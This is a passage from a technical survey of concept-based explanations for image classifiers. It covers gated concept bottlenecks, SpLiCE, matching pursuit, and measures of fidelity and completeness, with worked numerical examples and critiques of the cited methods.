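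We can measure how often an autoencoder finds the true concepts only when those concepts are known. Tang and colleagues built synthetic data with 1,000 known concept directions in 768 dimensions. An autoencoder that keeps the $K$ largest scores recovered 84.90% of the directions almost exactly. One with the ReLU and penalty described above recovered none, and its best matches had an average similarity of 0.205. This test used synthetic data and one setting for each method, so it cannot settle which design is better on real networks, but it shows that the choice of autoencoder can change the concepts completely.

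They propose feature anchoring, which ties a few units to directions known in advance and so leaves less freedom for the rest. On the synthetic data, this raised recovery from 84.90% to 87.63%. On CLIP features of ImageNet, with 30 anchors, the average similarity to the best match rose from 0.517 to 0.851. However, both the anchors and the targets in the ImageNet test were average features of whole classes. A dictionary that matches them well has units for classes such as "robin" and "modem", so explaining a classification as a sum of these units adds little to the label.

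Another way to limit the freedom is to forbid overlapping directions. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) looks for a rotation of the feature space in which each image region exceeds the threshold on only a few axes. A full rotation loses no information, so the remainder in the identity is zero. But there can be no more concepts than features, and the directions for "red" and "car" must be at right angles even if they overlap in the network.

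## Choosing a few concepts for each input

A sparse decision layer gives each class one short list of concepts, but images of the same class can need different concepts, as ImageNet's pineapples do. If a bird is photographed from behind, its bill is hidden, so the bill concepts on its species' list don't apply. A longer list would cover more photographs but make every explanation longer.

A sparse layer also lets most of the concept bank influence the logits for each input. Concept scores are almost never exactly zero, so any concept with a nonzero weight for some class affects that class's logit. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) reports how many concepts influence at least one logit for an average ImageNet image. The count is 4,238 of 4,521 for Label-Free CBM and 3,019 of 4,300 for VLG-CBM, although VLG-CBM uses only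 five concepts per class. These counts overstate the work of finding out why the model chose one class over another, which requires reading only the concept lists for those two classes. They matter more to a reader who asks which concepts the model found in the image.

A gate addresses both problems. It multiplies each concept score by a number $g_i(x)$, usually 0 or 1, that depends on the input:

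$$z_k(x)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,s_i(x)\,w_{ki}+b_k .$$

In the first section's bird example, closing the gate for "red bill" removes its contribution of 2.40 and lowers the logit from 3.05 to 0.65. The class weights stay the same for every photograph, and only the set of open concepts changes.

### A gate computed from the image embedding

Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023), in *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models*, added such a gate to a concept model built on CLIP. The concept score is the usual dot product of the image's vector $h$ with the phrase's vector. A second set of learned vectors $v_i$, one per concept, gives the probability that each gate is open:

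$$p_i(x)=\sigma(h\cdot v_i),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} .$$

The gate is then a Bernoulli random variable, equal to 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the vectors $v_i$ and the class weights together and leaves CLIP frozen. Because the gates are a function of the image, the model can compute them for images it has never seen.

Training minimises

$$\sum_n\Big[\mathrm{CE}(x_n,y_n)+\beta\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i(x_n)\,\|\,\alpha\big)\Big],$$

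where CE is the cross-entropy on the true class label $y_n$, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\alpha)=p\log\frac{p}{\alpha}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\alpha}.$$

The prior $\alpha$ is the assumed probability that a gate is open, before any information from the image. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term is zero when $p=\alpha$ and grows as $p$ moves away from $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ close to zero, a gate stays closed unless opening it improves the classification.

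The paper prints a minus sign before the KL term. That sign belongs to the evidence lower bound, the log-likelihood minus the KL term, which training maximises. The equivalent loss to minimise is cross-entropy plus the KL term. Minimising the printed version would push the gates away from the prior, so they would tend to open.

Panousis and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.0001. At that prior, the KL term is 0.04 for a gate with an opening probability of 0.01, 3.91 for a probability of 0.5, and 9.21 for a gate that is certain to open. After multiplication by $\beta$, a gate that is certain to open adds only about 0.0009 to the loss for that image. Using a concept is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the cross-entropy by about 0.001, which helps to explain why hundreds of gates can stay open.

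A draw of 0 or 1 gives gradient descent nothing to work with, because a small change in $v_i$ usually leaves the draw unchanged. During training, a smooth substitute replaces it:

$$\tilde g_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{h\cdot v_i+\log u-\log(1-u)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1. Suppose $h\cdot v_i=2$, so the gate should open with probability 0.88. A draw of $u=0.3$ gives 0.99999, and $u=0.05$ gives 0.0001. Most values land near 0 or 1, but they change smoothly with $v_i$. (The paper prints $\log p_i$ where this formula has $h\cdot v_i$. Under the printed version, even a gate with probability 1 would open only half the time.)

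### Seven per cent of 4,505 concepts

The table gives the 2023 results with CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder and the concept banks from Label-Free CBM. The last column is the reported share of open gates multiplied by the size of the bank.

| Dataset | Concepts in the bank | Accuracy without gate | Accuracy with gate | Share open | Open per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 94.45% | 95.30% | 1.69% | about 2 |
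| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 79.00% | 80.50% | 3.38% | about 28 |
| CUB | 211 | 75.10% | 79.50% | 13.4% | about 28 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 54.40% | 52.58% | 8.00% | about 176 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 77.90% | 79.30% | 6.96% | about 313 |

The ImageNet result is highly sparse as a percentage, as Panousis and colleagues say, but 313 contributions are too many for a person to read. The decision layer is also dense, so each open concept has a weight for all 1,000 classes. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) cites a study in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts. The gated model uses fewer than 32 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, but far more on the two datasets with large concept banks.

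For one ImageNet photograph, the model activated 217 concepts. The four with the largest contributions suited the image, but the other 213 together could account for a small part of the logit or most of it.

Nearly all of the gated model's seven-point lead over Label-Free CBM on ImageNet came from its larger encoder. Label-Free CBM scored 71.98% with a ResNet-50 backbone, and the gated model scored 72.20% when Panousis and colleagues used CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder.

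A more basic problem is that the gate itself is unexplained. For ImageNet it has about 2.3 million weights (512 for each of 4,505 concepts), trained only on class labels. Nothing ties the weights that select "red bill" to the phrase "red bill". A reader can check the sum of the selected concepts' contributions but not why those concepts were selected. The selection can also carry information about the class. On CIFAR-10, only about two of 128 gates are open per image, so the model could identify a class by which two are open. The gate raised accuracy on four of the five datasets while discarding at least 86% of the scores. Some of that gain might come from removing noisy concepts, but some might come from the gate acting as a second, hidden classifier.

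The 2023 model draws its gates at random even at test time, so the same photograph can get different explanations on different runs. Each gate only multiplies a concept's CLIP score, so it can suppress a concept that CLIP wrongly scores high but cannot restore a visible concept that CLIP scores at zero.

Panousis and colleagues criticise class-wise methods for needing hand-chosen sparsity thresholds, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ play a similar role. Across six settings on CUB, the share of open concepts ranged from 14% to 38%, or about 30 to 80 concepts per image, and accuracy ranged from 79.7% to 82.2%.

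### Attributes tied to parts of the image

CLIP can give an attribute a high score even when the attribute is out of view, as with "red bill". Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2024) tried to fix this in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* with two linked levels. The upper level scores the whole image against the class names. The lower level cuts the image into 16 patches, enlarges each one and scores it against a list of attributes. On ImageNet, each class name has 20 attributes of its own. An attribute counts in a patch only if its gate and its class name's gate are both open. Each level has a decision layer, and the lower level's layer takes the highest logit over the patches.

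This model replaces random draws with a threshold at test time, so its explanations are repeatable. A concept counts as present if its probability exceeds the low threshold of 5%.

Linking the levels raised the lower level's ImageNet accuracy from 58.20% to 78.45%. Panousis and colleagues attribute the gain to context passing between the levels. But the upper level's concepts are the class names, so its choice of which attributes to allow gives the lower level information about the likely class. That information is imprecise, since the upper level keeps about 272 of the 1,000 names for an average image. The explanations are also long, because they combine those names with 15% of an attribute list that has up to 20,000 entries.

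### Three ways to build the gate

Panousis and Marcos later compared the Bernoulli gate with two alternatives. All three start from the same number, $\phi_i=h\cdot v_i$.

| Gate | Value during training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\sigma(\phi_i)$ | the sum of the gate values |
| Hard-concrete ($\ell_0$) | a smooth random draw, stretched and clipped | the expected number of nonzero gates |
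| Bernoulli | a smooth random draw | the KL term |

The $\ell_1$ gate applies the lasso's penalty to gates instead of weights. It is deterministic, but $\sigma$ never reaches zero, so the gate closes completely only after thresholding. The hard-concrete gate produces exact zeros during training. It takes a smooth draw $s$ like the one above, stretches it to $1.2s-0.1$, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.05 stretches to −0.04 and is clipped to 0, a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a draw of 0.95 stretches to 1.04 and is clipped to 1.

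After training, Panousis and Marcos froze the gates, turned them into zeros and ones with a threshold, and retrained the class weights. They report the threshold that gave the best balance of sparsity, accuracy and agreement with human labels. The table shows the results for CUB's 312 attributes, with scores from a larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14).

| Gate | Open concepts per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
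| $\ell_1$ | about 8 | 68.8% |
| Bernoulli | about 14 | 76.4% |
| Hard-concrete | about 51 | 83.2% |

Accuracy rises with the number of open concepts, so the table does not show that one gate is better. When Panousis and Marcos compared the gates at equal sparsity, the gates had similar accuracy. The choice of gate matters less than the number of concepts it leaves open. With every gate, fewer than a fifth of the selected concepts matched human labels.

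A simpler rule, which kept the 16 attributes with the highest CLIP scores in each image, gave 34.2% accuracy, less than half of what the Bernoulli gate achieved with about 14. Some phrases may score high on nearly every bird, so the simple rule would select them even though they do little to distinguish species. The learned gate can avoid those phrases, but its choice of attributes can also carry information about the species to the classifier. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

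### A gate that depends on the concept's own score

Schrodi and colleagues use a much simpler gate. Their model takes its concepts from the classifier's own features with CRAFT's factorisation. Each concept score is the cosine similarity between the feature vector and the concept direction. Each concept then has one learned offset $o_i$, in place of a vector of 512 weights, and the gated score takes one of three forms:

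- ReLU: $\max(0,\,s_i-o_i)$
- JumpReLU: $s_i$ if $s_i>o_i$, and 0 otherwise
- TopK: $s_i-o_i$ for the $k$ concepts where this difference is largest, and 0 for the rest

With an offset of 0.3, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.2 under ReLU and stays at 0.5 under JumpReLU, while a score of 0.25 becomes 0 under both. An open gate is now easy to explain, because it means the concept scored above its threshold or was among the $k$ concepts that exceeded their thresholds by the most. A sparse layer with the elastic-net penalty follows, so the model limits the number of concepts both per image and per class.

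The table gives the ImageNet results for 3,000 discovered concepts. The last column is the NCC at 95%, computed for the predicted class only. The black-box model scored 80.9%.

| Gate | Active concepts per image | Accuracy | Concepts for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 79.80% | 8.8 |
| Bernoulli gate of 2023 | 1,996 | 77.42% | not reported |
| ReLU | 47.8 | 79.07% | 3.8 |
| JumpReLU | 42.8 | 79.49% | 5.1 |
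| TopK | 42.0 | 79.32% | 5.0 |

Limiting each image to about 42 concepts reduced accuracy by less than half a point. The Bernoulli gate kept two thirds of the concepts active, far more than the 7% in the original experiment with CLIP scores. Its sparsity evidently depends on the features and concepts used. On CUB, it kept all 200 concepts active, compared with 64 for TopK.

The last column shows that even without a gate, about nine concepts covered most of the predicted class's logit, because the penalty on the weights had kept each class's list short. The gate reduced nine to about five. It is far more useful for listing what the model found in the whole image, where it reduced 3,000 concepts to 42. One drawback of TopK is that it gives a plain photograph as many concepts as a crowded one. With $k = 42$, the average was 42.0.

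Class differences remain large. Goldfish and jigsaw puzzles typically needed a single concept, while golden retrievers and monasteries needed many more.

Early versions of the model relied too heavily on one concept. Schrodi and colleagues therefore added concept dropout, which switches off a random 10 to 20% of the concepts at each training step to make the decision layer spread its weight over more of them. Dropout sometimes improved accuracy too, but it can mislead an auditor. If the original classifier recognises a class by one cue, such as a photographic artefact, a layer trained with dropout will spread that reliance over several concepts, making the classifier look less dependent on the cue than it is. The model also learns its decisions from the true labels, so only its concepts come from the original classifier.

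### Describing an embedding instead of a decision

SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, has no classes and needs no training. It takes one image's CLIP vector and rewrites it as a sum of a few word vectors. The vocabulary holds the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from the captions of a large web dataset, after removal of near-duplicates. If $C$ has one column per word and $z$ is the image's vector, SpLiCE finds the weights $w$ that minimise

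$$\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\ge 0 .$$

This is a lasso that runs separately for each image. Its "observations" are the 512 entries of the vector, and its "variables" are the 15,000 words. Bhalla and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that an image typically keeps 5 to 20 words.

The weights cannot be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. A negative weight could not stand in for an antonym either, since CLIP does not place words such as "day" and "night" in opposite directions. Allowing negative weights made the reconstruction slightly closer, but the chosen words were less like human captions of the same images.

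CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, so sums of word vectors with positive weights approximate image vectors poorly. Before choosing concepts, SpLiCE corrects for this by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescaling each result to length one.

The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts by addition. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures on one canvas and expressing the canvas's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' vectors. On ImageNet the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the 0.5 each that addition predicts. The weighted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the canvas's vector, so addition is only a rough approximation.

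The sparse version keeps much of the information CLIP uses to classify images without further training. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a scene dataset, and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007, a dataset of everyday objects. But the rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals, by cosine similarity, than vectors rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing information is non-semantic, such as camera angle. This is plausible, but a particular classifier may still use that information.

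SpLiCE works well as a summary of what CLIP encodes. It listed "lilac flowers" for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation photographs show purple flowers. For kimonos it listed "doll", although every photograph showed a real person, which suggests a bias in CLIP rather than a fact about the images.

None of this says why a classifier chose a class. Suppose SpLiCE describes a photograph of a tern as 0.5 "seabird", 0.3 "beach" and 0.1 "red bill", and a linear classifier on CLIP features has to separate two tern species. What matters is the difference between the two species' weight vectors. Say its dot products with the three word vectors are 0, 0.2 and 6:

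| Word | Weight in the description | Effect on the gap between the two logits |
|---|---|---|
| Seabird | 0.5 | 0 |
| Beach | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Red bill | 0.1 | 0.60 |

"Red bill" has the smallest weight in the description but decides the classification. A slightly larger $\lambda$ could drop it from the explanation, even though the description would barely change. This can happen because the per-image lasso chooses words that rebuild the vector, regardless of how the classifier uses them. Anyone who uses SpLiCE to explain a classifier should report each word's effect on the logit and the part of the logit left unexplained, which may be large because the words rebuild the vector only loosely.

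### Matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit builds the same kind of description one concept at a time. It starts with the whole image vector as the residual, the part still to be explained. At each step it picks the concept direction most closely aligned with the residual, refits the weights of all the chosen concepts by least squares, and subtracts their weighted sum from the image vector to get the new residual. It stops when the residual is small enough or after a set number of concepts, which lets the user choose the length of the list. Least squares also does not shrink the weights as the lasso does.

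Take an image vector (3, 1) and three concepts: "bird" at (1, 0), "red bill" at (0.6, 0.8) and "vehicle" at (0, −1). Pursuit first picks "bird" with a weight of 3, which leaves a residual of (0, 1). The residual's alignment is 0.8 with "red bill" and −1 with "vehicle". The standard algorithm ignores the sign, so it picks "vehicle" and describes the image as 3 × bird − 1 × vehicle. If only positive weights are allowed, it picks "red bill", and the refit gives 2.25 × bird + 1.25 × red bill. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector exactly, but only the second makes sense as a description of the image.

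Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, use a hierarchy of categories to exclude such combinations. On ImageNet the hierarchy comes from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and has 14 levels. They represent each class by the average CLIP vector of its images and each broader category by the average of its children. The concept directions are the differences between each category and its parent, so a cat's vector is a sum along a path:

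$$\text{cat}=\text{animal}+(\text{mammal}-\text{animal})+(\text{cat}-\text{mammal}).$$

Without the differences, the shortest description of a cat would be "cat". The search starts at the top of the hierarchy and considers only the children of the category it chose last, so "vehicle" cannot follow "animal". Because an early mistake would make the rest of the path wrong, the method uses beam search, which keeps several partial paths and extends those with the smallest residuals. A linear classifier then predicts the class from the resulting weights.

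On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this method recovered the true path more accurately than ordinary pursuit and than a concept bottleneck trained on labelled concepts. Its classification accuracy was comparable overall, and higher than that of the other interpretable methods on ImageNet with few training images per class.

The measure of success favours the method, because every path the method can return is valid and a wrong path still shares its upper levels with the right one. If a dog is mistaken for a cat, "animal" and "mammal" still count as correct. The explanation is also close to a restatement of the label, since every cat is a mammal. The difference vectors would be the informative part. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "polar bear" minus "bear" might represent white fur, but photographs of polar bears also contain more ice on average than those of other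 bears, so the difference vector would include both.

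## Measuring agreement with the original classifier

A concept model can use sensible concepts and classify well but still explain the original classifier poorly. Most of the models described so far learned their final layer from the true class labels, so their training did not reward repeating the original classifier's mistakes. Testing whether a concept model explains the original classifier requires comparing the two models' outputs on the same inputs.

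### Agreement rate and logit error

Let $f_k(x)$ be the black-box model's logit for class $k$ and $\hat f_k(x)$ the concept model's. Over $N$ inputs,

$$\text{agreement rate}=\frac1N\sum_{n}\mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_n)=\arg\max_k \hat f_k(x_n)\Big],$$

$$\text{logit error}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_n\lVert f(x_n)-\hat f(x_n)\rVert_2^2}\,.$$

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which the concept model and the original classifier choose the same class. The logit error is the typical distance between their lists of logits. Neither measure uses the true labels. The table shows the original classifier and two concept models on a photograph of a tern, which the original classifier classifies as a gull.

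| Model | Gull | Tern | Heron | Prediction | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | gull | |
| Concept model A | 4.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 | tern | 0.22 |
| Concept model B | 9.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | gull | 6.31 |

Model A follows the logits closely but gives a different answer, which happens to be correct, so a test of accuracy would favour it. Model B gives the same answer as the original but widens the gap between gull and tern from 0.2 to 7, so its explanation would make a near tie look like a clear decision. Both prediction agreement and logit error are therefore worth reporting. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no prediction but raises the logit error, so it is fairer to first subtract each model's average logit for an image from its logits for that image.

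A high agreement rate can come entirely from images that the original classifier gets right. If the original is right on 90% of images and the concept model is right on all of them, the two agree on 90% of images but on none of the original's mistakes. Those mistakes are usually the decisions an auditor most wants to explain, so it helps to report agreement on them separately.

Average agreement also doesn't show how well an explanation fits the input it is meant to explain. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) therefore require a sparse linear explanation to reproduce the black-box output exactly at that input, while keeping its average error on nearby inputs low. Their explanations use input features instead of concepts. LIME, which fits a small linear model around one input, sometimes had a lower average error than their method, but it did not reproduce the output it was explaining. A concept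 explanation can meet the same requirement if it lists the unexplained part of the logit as a separate term.

### Training on labels or on the classifier's outputs

The training target can matter a great deal. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* presents MM-CBM, which adds one concept layer to CLIP's image vector and another to its text vector, so every image and class name gets a score for each concept. A class's logit is the sum of the five largest products of matching scores, after rescaling. The standard version learns partly from true class labels. A second version instead uses CLIP's top prediction as the label, and its loss penalises differences between its output probabilities and CLIP's.

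The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first column gives CLIP's accuracy when it classifies from class names alone. DTD is a set of texture photographs.

| Dataset | CLIP | MM-CBM trained on CLIP's outputs | MM-CBM trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.3 | 74.7 | 81.9 |
| CUB | 62.3 | 61.7 | 75.0 |
| DTD | 55.3 | 34.7 | 75.6 |

On CUB, the concept model trained on labels is 12.7 points more accurate than CLIP, so the two must disagree on at least 12.7% of the photographs. The higher accuracy is useful if the model is meant to replace CLIP, but the disagreement makes it a worse explanation of CLIP. Training on CLIP's outputs instead removes most of the accuracy gap on ImageNet and CUB, but not on DTD, where the concept model must still disagree with CLIP on at least a fifth of the images.

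Even the close match on CUB is only a match in accuracy, and it does not show how often the two models agree.

### Completeness and ConceptSHAP

A concept model may also disagree with the black-box model because its concepts leave out something the black-box model uses. In Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, this became a measurable quantity called completeness. They split a trained network at some layer, so that the first part turns the input into activations and the second part, $h$, turns activations into class probabilities. The concept scores $v(x)$ are dot products of the activations with the concept directions. Scores below a threshold become zero, and the rest are rescaled. A small network $g$ then learns to turn the scores back into activations, which go through the unchanged $h$. The completeness score is

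$$\eta=\frac{\max_g \Pr\big[\,h(g(v(x)))\text{ predicts } y\,\big]-a}{\Pr\big[\,f(x)\text{ predicts } y\,\big]-a},$$

where $y$ is the true label and $a$ is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they support the same accuracy as the full network.

Their example of why concepts need a joint score is a model that computes XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its yes-or-no concepts are present. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, knowing all but one gives no information about the output, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added and then becomes 1. A method that tests concepts one at a time could miss all of them.

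To divide the completeness among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. For a set $C$ of $m$ concepts, the ConceptSHAP value of concept $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{i\}}\frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\Big[\eta(S\cup\{i\})-\eta(S)\Big].$$

The Shapley value of concept $i$ is the average gain in completeness from adding it, over all orders of adding the concepts. The values add up to the completeness of the whole set, interchangeable concepts get equal values, and a concept that never helps gets zero. If the classifier's output is the XOR of two concepts, each concept adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets ½.

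ConceptSHAP divides importance between duplicate concepts. If "red bill" and "reddish beak" each give a completeness of 0.9 alone and still 0.9 together, each gets 0.45, and a reader could mistake one very important concept for two that are half as important. ConceptSHAP values also describe a whole dataset or class, so they do not measure how much a concept added to the logit for one photograph.

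Yeh and colleagues used completeness to discover concepts as well as to grade them. Their method adjusts the concept directions to raise the network's recovered accuracy, while keeping each concept close to its most similar image patches and different from the other concepts. They tested it on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Twenty people looked at the patches nearest to each discovered concept and named the shape the patches shared, with eight people testing each method. They found all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 with PCA, 3.8 with k-means and 3.0 with a version of ACE. Only the new method used the labels to choose directions, so this test suited it.

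On photographs of 50 animal species, the method found a grass-texture concept that mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which suggests that the network used the background. On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The network was 90% accurate on this two-class task, so predictions made from the four concepts were about 88.8% accurate. The concepts' ConceptSHAP values were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, so the values are approximate at best.

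Yeh and colleagues also ran the original network on edited reviews. Adding five phrases typical of the most negative concept to each review lowered the average predicted score from 0.516 to 0.103. Adding phrases from the most positive concept instead raised it to 0.678. This is direct evidence about the network, although any sentiment classifier would react to a phrase like "wasting my time".

The completeness score has a serious flaw as a measure of agreement because it uses the true labels. Concepts can score 1 even if they lead to different mistakes from the network's.

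### From reconstruction error to fidelity

Kůr and colleagues compare outputs directly. Many discovery methods compute concept scores $s(x)$ from a feature vector $h$ and then rebuild the features from the scores as $\hat h$. Three errors follow, each a root mean square over the inputs:

- The reconstruction error, RE, is the distance between $h$ and $\hat h$.
- The fidelity error, FE, is the distance between the original outputs and the outputs that the unchanged decision layer gives for $\hat h$.
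- The completeness error, MCE, is the smallest distance from the original outputs that any function of the concept scores can reach.

The three are linked by

$$\mathrm{MCE}\;\le\;\mathrm{FE}\;\le\;L\cdot\mathrm{RE},$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the decision layer, the most by which it can magnify a change in its input. The first inequality holds because rebuilding the features and applying the original decision layer is itself one function of the concept scores, so the best function does at least as well. For the second, a class logit with weights $w$ changes by $w\cdot(h-\hat h)$ when $\hat h$ replaces $h$, and this is never larger than $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert$. For a single logit, $L$ is therefore the length of the weight vector.

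Take features (2, 1) and class weights (3, 4) with no bias, so the logit is 6 + 4 = 10. A single concept along the first axis has a score of 2 and reconstructs (2, 0), which gives a logit of 6 and a fidelity error of 4. The remainder, (0, 1), has length 1, so the reconstruction error is 1. The weight vector has length 5, so the fidelity error can be at most 5 × 1 = 5. Other remainders of length 1 give fidelity errors from 0 to 5. A remainder of (0.8, −0.6) does not change the logit, because 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, while (0.6, 0.8) changes it by 5.

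The completeness error can be much smaller than the fidelity error. Add a second image with features (4, 2), so that in both images the second feature is half the first:

| Features | Original logit | Concept score | Logit from the reconstruction | Logit from the rule "5 × score" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| (4, 2) | 20 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

The fidelity error is about 6.3, but the completeness error is 0, because multiplying the score by 5 recovers both logits. The original weight along this concept is 3. The other 2 come from the second feature, which no concept represents. The new rule assigns all 5 to the first concept because the two features always occur together. Similarly, a refitted layer can attribute the effect of water on a classifier's decision to webbed feet.

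Kůr and colleagues tested how tight the bounds on fidelity error are, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They fitted five methods, including NMF, PCA and a sparse autoencoder, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. Just before the decision layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound in every case. Reconstruction errors were mostly in directions to which the decision layer is not very sensitive. The bound is therefore a reliable upper limit but a poor estimate of the error, which anyone who has the model can measure directly.

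They also trained new heads on the concept scores to estimate the completeness error. The new heads' error was at most about 9% lower than that of the original decision layer, so on this network nearly all the lost information was missing from the scores. With at most 50 concepts for 1,000 classes, a large loss is not surprising.

### When contributions add up exactly

There are three common ways to compute a concept's contribution from a reconstruction. Insertion adds the concept to an input with all concept scores at zero and measures the change in the logit. Occlusion sets the concept's score to zero and measures how much the logit falls. The third method multiplies the concept's score by the gradient of the logit. Kůr and colleagues prove that if the rebuilt features are a weighted sum of concept directions plus a constant, and the logit is a weighted sum of features, then all three methods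 agree and the contributions plus a constant add up exactly to the reconstructed logit. This holds no matter how complicated the step that computes the scores is.

The condition fails if we apply a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, or explain an earlier layer, where concepts can interact. For example, suppose the output is the product of two concept scores, both equal to 1. Insertion gives each concept a contribution of 0, because neither has any effect alone, while occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, because removing either makes the output 0. The contributions therefore add up to 0 or 2 instead of 1.

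Contributions can also add up exactly to the reconstructed logit when that logit is far from the original. In the example with features (2, 1), the single contribution is 6 and equals the reconstructed logit, but the classifier's logit is 10. In the ResNet-50 experiment, the four methods that met the condition had contributions that matched the reconstructed logit to within 0.00002, but the reconstructed logit of the predicted class missed the original by about 6. A chart of these contributions would explain the reconstructed logit instead of the classifier's. To explain the classifier's logit, the sum has to include the remainder, as in the identity for reading weights off an existing decision layer.

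### Reporting what the concepts leave out

Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the remainder into the explanation. It breaks up the class weights instead of the features. As *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes it, the method first trains a linear classifier to detect each labelled concept and takes its weight vector as the concept direction $c_j$. A greedy search then picks a few directions for each class and writes the class weights as

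$$w_k=\sum_j \alpha_{kj}\,c_j+r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the residue. Multiplying by the feature vector splits the logit into one contribution per concept, $\alpha_{kj}\,(c_j\cdot h)$, plus the residue's share $r_k\cdot h$ and the bias. The concept directions come from the same recipe as TCAV's, but *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that TCAV can use any layer, whereas this method works at the one just before the logits.

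For class weights of (3, 4) and a concept along the first axis, the coefficient is 3, leaving a residue of (0, 4). On features (2, 1), the concept contributes 6 and the residue 4. The explanation reproduces the logit of 10, but 40% of it comes from the residue, which the concept does not cover. Because nothing is retrained, the explanation cannot diverge from the classifier. A large residue might mean that the concept list is too short or that the classifier uses something people have no word for, and the decomposition does not show which.

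*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead fits a new model to the classifier's predictions in two steps. First, a linear model with a lasso penalty predicts the classifier's chosen class from attributes that people have labelled in each image, without using the true class labels. Second, a linear model on the classifier's features improves the match, using only a few directions in feature space. The attributes are fitted first because a model that learned both parts at once could ignore them and copy the original decision layer.

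They used 112 object and part labels from ADE20k, a separate set of annotated scenes, to explain a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. They also grouped the network's 365 classes into broader categories to make easier versions of the task, and explained two bird classifiers. The table gives the percentage of predictions that each explanation matched. The ceiling is the percentage matched on the same images by a linear model that could use all the network's features.

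| Classifier | Attributes only | With extra directions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, indoor or outdoor | 95.7 (6 attributes) | not needed | 97.7 |
| Scenes, 16 categories | 46.2 (29 attributes) | over 75 (8 directions) | 78.0 |
| Birds, concept bottleneck model | 29.4 | over 80 (8 directions) | |
| Birds, standard ResNet-18 | 26.6 | near the ceiling (32 directions) | |

Six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) almost completely predict whether the network will call a scene indoor or outdoor. With 16 categories, the attributes match only 46.2% of the predictions, ranging from 99.0% for home and hotel scenes to 0% for seven of the other categories. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that home scenes are overrepresented in ADE20k. If so, always answering "home" would match many predictions, and the 46.2% should be compared with that baseline.

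Koh and colleagues built their concept bottleneck model to classify birds from 112 attributes, yet ELUDE could predict only 29.4% of its outputs from the true attributes. On average, only two of the ten most important attributes for a species in the bottleneck's own weights were also in ELUDE's top ten. One reason for the low agreement is that the bottleneck classifies from graded scores, which hold more information than yes-or-no labels. Another is scarce data, since Ramaswamy and colleagues had only about 3,500 images for fitting 200 classes.

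Unlike the 2018 method, ELUDE can give an attribute a negative weight. For a jail cell, the 2018 method lists a cage, a toilet, a grille door, a vent, a ticket window and a water tank. ELUDE lists a grille door, a bar, a painting, a sink, a bed and sky, some of which lower the score. The 65.9% that Ramaswamy and colleagues cite for the 2018 method is the share of the network's neurons that the method can describe, so it is not comparable with the percentages in the table.

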